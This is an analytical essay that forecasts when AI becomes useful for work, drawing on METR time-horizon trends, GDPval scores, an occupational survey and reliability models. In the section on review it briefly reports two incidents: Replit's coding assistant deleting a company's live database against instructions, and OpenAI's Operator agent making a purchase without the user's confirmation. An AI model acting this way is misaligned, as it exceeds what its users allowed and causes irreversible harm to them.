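The November update also tested judgment, and the models did worse. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the contrast to reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. It works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor,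 a computer scientist, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

### When would the horizon reach a month?

To extend the trend, a forecaster counts how many doublings separate the current horizon from the target and multiplies by the doubling time:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Take a working month of 160 hours as the target and Opus 4.6's 12 hours as the start. The target is 13.3 times as long, which is 3.7 doublings. That takes 26 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 13 months if it doubles every 3.6. Starting from the newest value, a 40-hour week, leaves only two doublings:

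| Starting point | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.7 | 26 months (April 2028) | 13 months (March 2027) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2 | 14 months (January 2028) | 7 months (June 2027) |

The newer starting point moves the slow forecast three months earlier and the fast one three months later. An increase from 12 hours to 40 is 1.7 doublings. If that increase took the nine months from February to November, the horizon doubled about every 5.2 months, which is between the rates used in the two forecasts. This comparison is rough because the values come from different sets of tasks and GPT-6 Astra was already in use by October. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months comes from a trend through many models, so it is better evidence than these two points.

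The predicted date also depends on the starting value, which is uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, models would reach a one-month horizon 18 months later at the faster rate, in August 2027. If it was 66 hours, the high end, they should have reached a month in under five months, by July 2026. The November update suggests they had only reached a week, so the high end now looks too high. If the newest models have horizons of 20 to 80 hours, the faster rate gives dates between March and October 2027.

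Even the slow forecast is earlier than the 2025 paper's. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, recalls in a note for METR (2026) that they extended their trend to a work month of 167 hours and arrived at 2030.

### Errors in the human times

The scale depends on how long the tasks take people, which METR often doesn't know accurately. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. The long tasks are the worst measured; in the January set, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

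Random errors tend to inflate the time estimates for the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if somebody overestimated it. Barry's attempt to correct for this cut the estimated horizons of leading models by around 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%. Failed human attempts bias the estimates in the other direction, because if half the people who try a task fail, the average time of those who succeed understates how hard it is.

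ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much such problems matter. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

Doubling times are more reliable than horizons because errors that affect all tasks equally cancel out. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. If a horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast moves by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Changing the doubling time by 10% moves the June 2027 date by only three weeks.

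Errors that grow with the length of the task don't cancel. Tom Cunningham, one of Kwa's colleagues, pointed out that if METR's estimates for long tasks are too high or too low as a group, it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data to check. The robustness check also doesn't show which period's trend a forecaster should extend, and that choice changes the predicted date of a month-long horizon by seven months, even from the newest starting point.

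A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimated horizon. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. Most of the difference came from five research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, so the scores may be genuine, but the estimate is still fragile because it depends so heavily on five tasks.

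Because of the curve's shape, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which it hadn't really done, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. Barry tried a range of other curves, and most gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, though nearly always within METR's wide intervals.

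### Does a doubling always mean the same improvement?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this in October 2026 using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people.

The assumption held for most lengths but failed between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. The new method substantially changed the horizons of several models from the GPT-4 period but had little effect on those of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have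 grown exponentially.

*BRIDGE* (2026) supports the general relationship. It also estimated difficulty from models' results on METR's tasks, and found that a linear relationship with the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. Even with that overall fit, the relationship could still be flat in the middle of the range.

Forecasts depend on how difficulty changes with task length above 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian had no data. If difficulty rises more steeply there, extending the horizon from a week to a month will take more improvement than extending it from a day to a week, and the doubling time will lengthen even if the underlying ability improves at the same pace. If difficulty stops rising with length, the horizon could jump. The longer tasks in METR's November update should eventually help settle this, if METR can establish how long people take to complete them.

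Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues more broadly that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small increase in score may correspond to a huge gain in real ability or almost none. Measuring ability in hours doesn't fully solve this problem, as the flat stretch shows. But task length is still useful in itself to someone deciding what to delegate, even if equal increases in length don't require equal gains in ability.

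### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and automatic grading, and requires little prior context. METR scores its tasks on sixteen signs of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above eight. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of grading it automatically.

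The tasks may also favour AI in less visible ways. Kwa explains that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could produce a selection effect. He also says that AI companies can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kind of work METR tests, and much less at work that is hard to grade automatically, such as explaining to a director why yoghurt sales fell.

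Even so, the trend can still help forecast messy work if the gap between clean and messy work stays constant. If the horizon for messy work is a tenth of METR's, it is 3.3 doublings behind, so it would reach any given length a year later at the faster rate, or almost two years later at the slower one. But the delay will keep growing if models improve faster at work that a computer can grade than at work that needs judgment. The November tests of judgment make that a serious possibility. They show that the gap exists, but METR will have to repeat them on later models to find out whether it is growing.

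*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR makes AI look too weak. People also fail some of these tasks, so the paper proposes comparing models with human reliability instead of a fixed 50%. Its horizon is the longest task at which the model succeeds more often than people do, and it doubled every 1.9 months over a period when METR's doubled every 6.8. A human comparison is fairer in principle, but this version is unstable. Success rates for both the model and people fall as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where the two curves cross. When the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement moves that point a long way. Kwa also says that people often failed METR's tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, which would make human reliability look lower than it is.

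### Can the pace last?

Past data don't determine which curve to extend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of trend to METR's January data. All four fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The choice of curve matters less for a target two doublings away than for a distant one, because the curves have less time to diverge.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that AI companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning as quickly as they did after 2024. They could do so while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total, which a company can't multiply tenfold every year for long. On this view, the seven-month rate is normal and the faster rate was temporary.

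On the other hand, AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

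The time horizon hasn't shown a comparable jump. A doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) METR estimated in January for models since 2024, although the tasks have changed since then. It is much shorter than seven months, so the slowdown hadn't clearly begun by November either. For the next two doublings, 3.6 months is the more natural central assumption, and seven months is a reasonable slow case. Beyond that, the trend alone is a weak basis for a forecast.

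### From a time horizon to a date for usefulness

A forecaster who wants to know when AI will help with a task first has to replace METR's 50% with the break-even success rate for that task. METR's formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

If a person needs only 30% of attempts to succeed, as the analyst does, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 49 hours instead of 12. If errors are serious and hard to spot, so that the break-even rate is the 74% calculated earlier, the horizon was about two hours. The difference between the two horizons is 4.5 doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate, which is longer than the delay from any of the measurement errors above. The 49-hour figure is uncertain, however, because it exceeds the length of METR's longest tasks at the time and depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

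The break-even rate depends on review time, and METR's tasks need almost none because a program grades them. Reviewing a month's worth of code or analysis might take a person days. If review time grows faster than task length, longer horizons will bring smaller savings than the trend suggests. Kwa writes that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work by hand. He also warns that doubling the horizon may not halve the human effort. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

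Experiments can measure the speed-up directly. In a pilot with one programming task, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

The forecast also depends on what the worker already knows. The analyst's report takes her ten hours, but a capable newcomer who didn't know the stores, the data or the director might need thirty. An AI model is in the newcomer's position, so it needs a horizon of thirty hours at her break-even rate. That adds 1.6 doublings to the wait, or about six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. She could shorten the wait by writing down what she knows, but the extra time spent on instructions would raise the break-even rate. The calculation also only works if models are improving at explaining grocery sales about as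 quickly as they are at software.

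## Does the trend hold in other occupations?

No field outside software has a record of AI progress as long and detailed as METR's. The three nearest substitutes are a survey in which workers grade AI output on tasks from their own occupations, an index of complete freelance projects, and GDPval. AI improved on all three, but the pace looks very different on each, partly because their criteria for success differ.

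### GDPval scores since 2024

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It considered occupations in those sectors whose tasks are at least 60% digital, and picked the ones with the highest total wages. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, accountants, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations, using a file of notes and a file of screenshots.

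The published scores come from the blind comparisons described earlier, which cover 220 of the tasks and use graders from the same occupation. In the original study, Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for every task and had three people grade each output. Graders could sometimes have guessed which work was the model's, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed 29% of the time, so a score close to 100% may be out of reach even for a model that is better than the professionals.

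The public leaderboard gives both outright wins and wins plus ties, as Epoch AI explains. With ties included, scores rose like this:

| Model | Release | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The GPT-4o score comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, the Claude score from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the other two from OpenAI's announcements. Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models up to 2025 as roughly linear. Scores rose by 3 percentage points a month between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and by a similar 3.5 a month between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. This can't continue for much longer, because a straight line would pass 100% by about September 2026. GPT-5.5 was also only 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI,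 and other companies' models scored lower than GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

OpenAI then changed the measure. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores from a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. This version uses the same 220 tasks, but a panel of judges compares models' outputs with each other instead of with a professional's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time, so models kept improving after April. But a forecaster can't use ratings against other models to work out how often a professional would accept the work.

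The newest model isn't always the best at these tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, while Sol took 45 turns, so Astra may have done less work on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current version of the leaderboard with 1,866 points, according to Artificial Analysis.

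### Uneven progress

Results on GDPval vary a lot around the average for its 44 occupations. In 2025, the strongest models were close to matching professionals on tasks from government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text.

Some of these differences were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to convert each file to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of decks with those errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five points. A forecaster who treated weak slides as a lasting limit on AI in consulting would have been too pessimistic.

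Missing context is harder to fix, because formatting checks can't supply information that only a colleague knows. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, so its scores apply only to the part of each occupation that someone can write down and hand over.

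AI also improves at different rates in different fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the September 2026 model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. On OpenAI's own design tasks, the score rose only from 47.4% to 50%. It rose from 30.5% to 40.9% on OpenAI's data science tasks, and from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1 on a test of converting printed string quartets into digital notation. A music publisher might have found the earlier model useless for that work and the later one useful.

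The apparent pace of progress can depend as much on how a test is scored as on the field it covers. On AutomationBench, which covers routine business workflows, OpenAI reported a rise from 18.1% to 41.4% between the same two models. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark and got 60% and 69%.

For the same reason, comparing percentages from different benchmarks tells us little. The best model on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also included finance and law, but its problems were much harder, and the best model scored 12%. Neither score measures the share of a lawyer's work that AI can do.

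### A rising tide or a crashing wave?

Mertens and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to cover a much wider range of work. They had GPT-5 turn tasks from the O*NET catalogue into short, self-contained scenarios. In one scenario, the worker prepares 10 to 12 slides on a software project that is three weeks late and explains why two company systems differ on how much of it is finished. This takes a person about four hours.

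The models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words. The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit raters in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater graded five models' answers to the same scenario on the nine-point scale and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers didn't tell raters that AI had written the answers. They discarded about a third of the data for poor quality, which left 17,205 ratings. Half the tasks took 2.5 hours or less.

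Mertens and colleagues studied how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, AI does short tasks almost perfectly and fails at nearly all long ones, with a narrow range of task lengths in between. As models improve, that range moves towards longer tasks, and workers whose tasks fall within it see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a short time. The researchers call this a crashing wave. If the success rate falls gently, AI improves at short and long tasks together, which they call a rising tide.

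The study found a rising tide. The average success rate was 60%, and it fell to about 52% for tasks ten times as long. The same kind of curve fitted to METR's data had a slope about three and a half times as steep, so the same increase in length would reduce the success rate from 60% to 34%. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% to about 65%. Expressed as a time horizon, this progress looks very fast, with a doubling time of 3.8 months. METR made its own comparison across fields in 2025 and, according to Mertens and colleagues, found doubling times of two to six months, with some exceptions, so software is not an outlier on that measure.

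But a doubling time is misleading when the curve is this flat. If tasks ten times longer are only slightly harder, a model whose success rate rises by 8 percentage points at every length also extends its 50% horizon about tenfold. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to describe progress as a gain of 8 to 11 percentage points a year. The horizon also depends heavily on the standard of work required. In the second quarter of 2024, it was about three hours for minimally sufficient answers and nine minutes for answers of average quality.

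The true curve may be steeper than the survey suggests. One of the week-long scenarios was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results. A week's work doesn't fit into 700 words, so the rater was probably judging a good outline. Random errors in the raters' time estimates would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that their tasks have many acceptable answers whereas METR's tend to have one, though all three explanations could be true.

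### The projection to 2029

Mertens and colleagues extended their trend and projected that by 2029 AI will succeed at most of these tasks 80% to 95% of the time, with a rate close to 90% for tasks that take a few hours. These rates are for minimally sufficient answers, and reaching them for better work would take several years longer. The projection assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that models keep improving as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025. The researchers call it an upper bound because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate and improvements in algorithms may be slowing.

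The GDPval results from 2026 make the survey's trend look more like a cautious estimate. The best GDPval score rose from 48% to 85% in eight months. At the pace the survey found for tasks of three to four hours, the same improvement would take more than three and a half years. The comparison is rough, because the models in GDPval could open files and use tools while those in the survey could only write a short reply, and companies may have trained their models with GDPval in mind. Still, the survey includes no model released after August 2025, and it is now hard to defend calling its trend the fastest plausible one.

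### Output that needs editing

Answers that needed editing also matter for hybrid work. A score of 6 means the answer needs minor edits, 5 means moderate edits, 4 means major edits, and anything lower means redoing most or all of it.

At least 90% of the answers scored 4 or more, and 60% scored 7 or more. So between 30% and 40% were useful only after editing, and at most 10% were not useful. If 30% needed edits and editing takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the worker still has to do 25% of the original work, plus review. Counting every answer below 7 as a failure would raise that 25% to 40%. If most of the edits were minor, she would have even less work left. These figures also include small and old models that nobody would choose today.

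### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index sets a much higher standard. It tests agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

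AI could have been useful to freelancers in 2025 even though it completed only 2.5% of projects. Suppose every project has ten parts, all ten must be right, and the AI's success on one part doesn't affect its success on the others. An agent that completes 2.5% of projects then gets 69% of the parts right, and one that completes 41.3% gets 92% right. A freelancer with the weaker agent could have kept about seven parts out of ten and redone the rest, as long as she could find the bad ones quickly.

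Real failures are less evenly spread than that. An agent that can't work with a certain type of file will fail at every part of a project that depends on that file type. In the extreme case, where each project suits AI completely or not at all, a score of 2.5% means AI helps with one project in forty. The index doesn't measure how evenly failures are spread, so it is weak evidence about hybrid work, though it is good evidence about delegating whole projects.

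The ten-part example also suggests how Mertens and METR could both be right. The success rate for parts rises by a third, from 69% to 92%, while the rate for whole projects rises more than sixteenfold. Mertens and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their slopes, which should be steeper in fields where longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another. A freelancer might therefore see AI improve gradually at the parts of her work (a rising tide), while her clients, who buy whole projects, see it improve abruptly (a crashing wave).

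### Which occupations benefit first?

Software developers had most of the advantages from the start. Their material is already digital and usually in one place, and automatic tests help check the output and train the models. Much of the job is still working out what users want, but a developer can delegate a lot before reaching that part.

Accountants and financial analysts also work mostly with digital material, and some of their output is easy to check because totals have to match. In the MIT survey, AI succeeded on 57% of tasks in business and finance and 56% in computing and mathematics when the models had all the information they needed. In an office, they often lack some of that information, such as the store closure for repairs that doesn't appear in the supermarket analyst's spreadsheet. If finance benefits later than software, limited access to data and unwritten context are likely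 to be important reasons.

Lawyers may have to wait longer for large savings, although nearly everything they produce is text. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate in the survey, at 47%, but from only 250 ratings. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, but checking whether an argument is sound or a contract has omitted something takes careful reading. Mistakes can also be expensive and go unnoticed for years, which raises the break-even success rate. AI should help with searching and summarising documents sooner than with advice that depends on what a client revealed about their real aims in a phone call.

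Community and social service tasks had a 62% success rate, higher than that of computing tasks. But the survey covers only tasks that AI can do in writing, and much of a social worker's job is visiting people, judging whether a home is safe and persuading a family to accept help. Case files also contain private information that employers may not let staff give to an AI model. AI could become useful for social workers' reports as early as it does for programmers' code, but save social workers far fewer hours than programmers.

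So benchmark scores alone are a poor guide to the order. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared gains on GDPval with changes in how business customers used the company's models. Use of the strongest models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That would account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with so few departments the correlation could be a coincidence.

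### Three ways to extend the same progress

Even for a single kind of task, the predicted date depends on what the forecaster assumes will stay constant. In the MIT survey, the success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from 50% to 65% in 15 months. If the trend is linear, the rate will keep rising by one percentage point a month. If it is logistic, the ratio of successes to failures will keep growing by the same percentage each month, so the success rate will climb quickly in the middle of its range and slow down as it nears 100%. If the failure rate is falling exponentially, it will halve about every 29 months.

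| Success rate | Linear | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | late 2026 | early 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 95% | early 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 99% | mid-2028 | 2033 | 2038 |

The predicted dates for AI reaching 80% differ by less than a year between the readings, while those for 99% differ by almost ten years. Most of the break-even rates calculated earlier are below 80%, so the choice of reading affects a forecast for hybrid work much less than a forecast for unsupervised AI.

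A small test is to fit each reading to the GDPval scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then predict GPT-5.5's score four months later. The linear reading gives 83%, the logistic 81% and the exponential 77%. The actual score was 84.9%, so the exponential reading was clearly too slow, but the other two predictions were too close together for one result to separate them. The linear reading must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the logistic reading is safer for high success rates.

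Exponential growth can also refer to the length of tasks, as on METR's chart, which makes the same data seem far more dramatic. If the survey's 50% horizon was three and a half hours in mid-2024 and doubled every 3.8 months, it reached a working month in about February 2026. On the logistic reading, AI at that point would still have failed at about 30% of the tasks that take a person an afternoon.

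## How reliable is AI on tasks it can sometimes do?

The best-known trends in AI capability, from METR, track the length of task that a model completes half the time. Much paid work needs more dependable results, so forecasts based on these trends may put the date when AI becomes useful years too early. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that useful work may require a success rate of 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%. He adds that METR knows this and uses 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate.

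The objection is sound when the AI's output is the final result. In hybrid work, only the output after review has to be reliable. Suppose AI fails on a share *f* of tasks, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the failures and redoes them correctly. The share of tasks with bad results that reach the client is then *f* × (1 − *d*). If the client tolerates one bad result in a hundred and the reviewer catches 98% of bad drafts, AI that fails half the time is good enough. If she catches 80%, the AI must succeed 95% of the time, and if nobody checks, it must succeed 99% of the time.

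In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between AI that helps a person and AI that works alone. They argue that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their faults because a person approves the code before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten might still help a person but shouldn't work alone.

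Review only prevents damage if it happens before the AI acts, because reviewing an action doesn't undo it. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The supermarket analyst avoids this risk as long as her agent can read the sales database but not change it.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

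Ord's 2025 model is a simple way to estimate how much shorter the horizon is at higher success rates. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Physicists describe radioactive decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. With *T*50 for that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

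success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*T*50)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, set the formula equal to *p* and take logarithms:

*t* = *T*50 × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For 80%, that is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For 99%, it is 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145 of it. If all horizons double at the same pace, the ratios also show how long a forecaster must wait for the stricter horizon to reach a given length after the 50% horizon has reached it:

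| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 0.074 | 26 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 66 months | 34 months |

On these figures, if nobody checks the work, a client who accepts one bad result in a hundred must wait 22 months longer than the 50% trend suggests, even at the faster rate. A reviewer who catches 80% of failures cuts the delay to 14 months, and one who catches 98% removes it.

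One explanation for a constant failure rate is that a long task has many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. A person can fix some of those mistakes. If a worker gives an eight-hour task to an agent with an eight-hour half-life, the agent fails half the time, so she spends an average of four hours redoing work. If she splits the task into two four-hour halves and checks the first before the agent starts the second, each half succeeds 71% of the time and she spends an average of 2.3 hours redoing work. With four parts, the average falls to 1.3 hours. The extra checks take time, and some tasks are hard to divide, but the half-life of an unsupervised agent understates what it can contribute when someone checks its work.

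### Where the constant rate fails

METR's original measurements gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, well within the error. The model does much worse on Claude Opus 4.6. Given a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR estimated just over one hour.

Ord had already changed his mind in February 2026, when he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton replaces *t*/*T*50 in the formula with (*t*/*T*50)^*k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as a task goes on if *k* is lower. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and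 worse on shorter ones. If *k* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of it.

That strengthens the objection that AI is unreliable for anyone who needs to use its work without checking it. At the faster doubling time, the delay between the 50% and 99% horizons grows from 22 months to 37.

The curve can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, which is what Ord's title suggests. Suppose an agent fails at a high constant rate on unfamiliar code and a low constant rate on familiar code. Most of its successes on long tasks will involve familiar code, so the average failure rate falls with length even though the rate within each task stays constant. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve is compatible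 with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or, with the right mixture of tasks, rises within a task.

If an AI's failure rate is constant during a task, succeeding four times in a row on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a four-hour task, so the horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter as long as the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría, in an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This would mean that the failure rate rises during a task, if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao found evidence against that assumption in four experiments with two openly available models. On an artificial task that a program could check step by step, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Longer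 lists in the request seemed to cause much of the drop.

Nobody yet knows whether this applies to office work. If it does, splitting a long job has the further advantage that the agent will do each part better when it isn't also handling the rest.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

A 99% horizon would answer the objection directly, but METR gives several reasons for not reporting one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and makes it hard to time people doing them. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on any faulty tasks. If grading mistakes make 2% of tasks impossible, a perfect model scores 98% and can't reach the 99% threshold at any task length.

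Faulty benchmark tasks are common enough to matter. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

The choice of curve matters even more. For Opus 4.6, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's curve gives about 20 seconds, and Hamilton's type of curve, fitted to the same 50% and 80% horizons, gives about eight seconds. Ord reports that across Hamilton's results, the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's, and that the data don't show which curve to prefer. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or between 16 and 30 months of progress. Any forecast that depends on a 99% horizon is uncertain by at least that much, even before accounting for how fast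 AI is improving.

METR expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trend at 50%, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, doubling every 212 and 213 days in the 2025 paper. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold while the 80% horizon grew only four- or fivefold. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two models, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and METR changed its tasks in between. Still, a forecaster who needs 80% reliability should extend the 80% trend rather than assume it follows the 50% trend by a fixed delay.

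### Which tasks will fail?

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. One might have a 50% chance of succeeding at every task, while another might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. The second is perfectly consistent, because repeating a task never changes the outcome.

Real agents are in between. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, sometimes completed another third, and never completed the rest. The pattern holds more widely in METR's data. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

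Consistency helps a worker only if she can tell which tasks the AI will fail. In GDPval, tasks take an average of 404 minutes to do unaided, and drafts take an average of 109 minutes to review. Assuming the AI succeeds half the time and its working time adds nothing to hers, a worker who tries it on everything spends 109 + 0.5 × 404 = 311 minutes per task, which makes her about 1.3 times as fast as before. If she knows beforehand which tasks the AI will fail, she can do those by hand in 404 minutes and spend 109 on each of the others. Her average then falls to 256.5 minutes, which makes her about 1.6 times as fast as she was unaided, with the same AI.

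Predicting where AI will fail helps only if the predictions are accurate enough. Suppose a worker correctly predicts success or failure 80% of the time. Skipping AI on the tasks where she expects it to fail makes her only 1.36 times as fast. If she is right less than 73% of the time, she should ignore her predictions, because AI would succeed on more than 27% of the tasks she would skip, which is enough to justify trying it.

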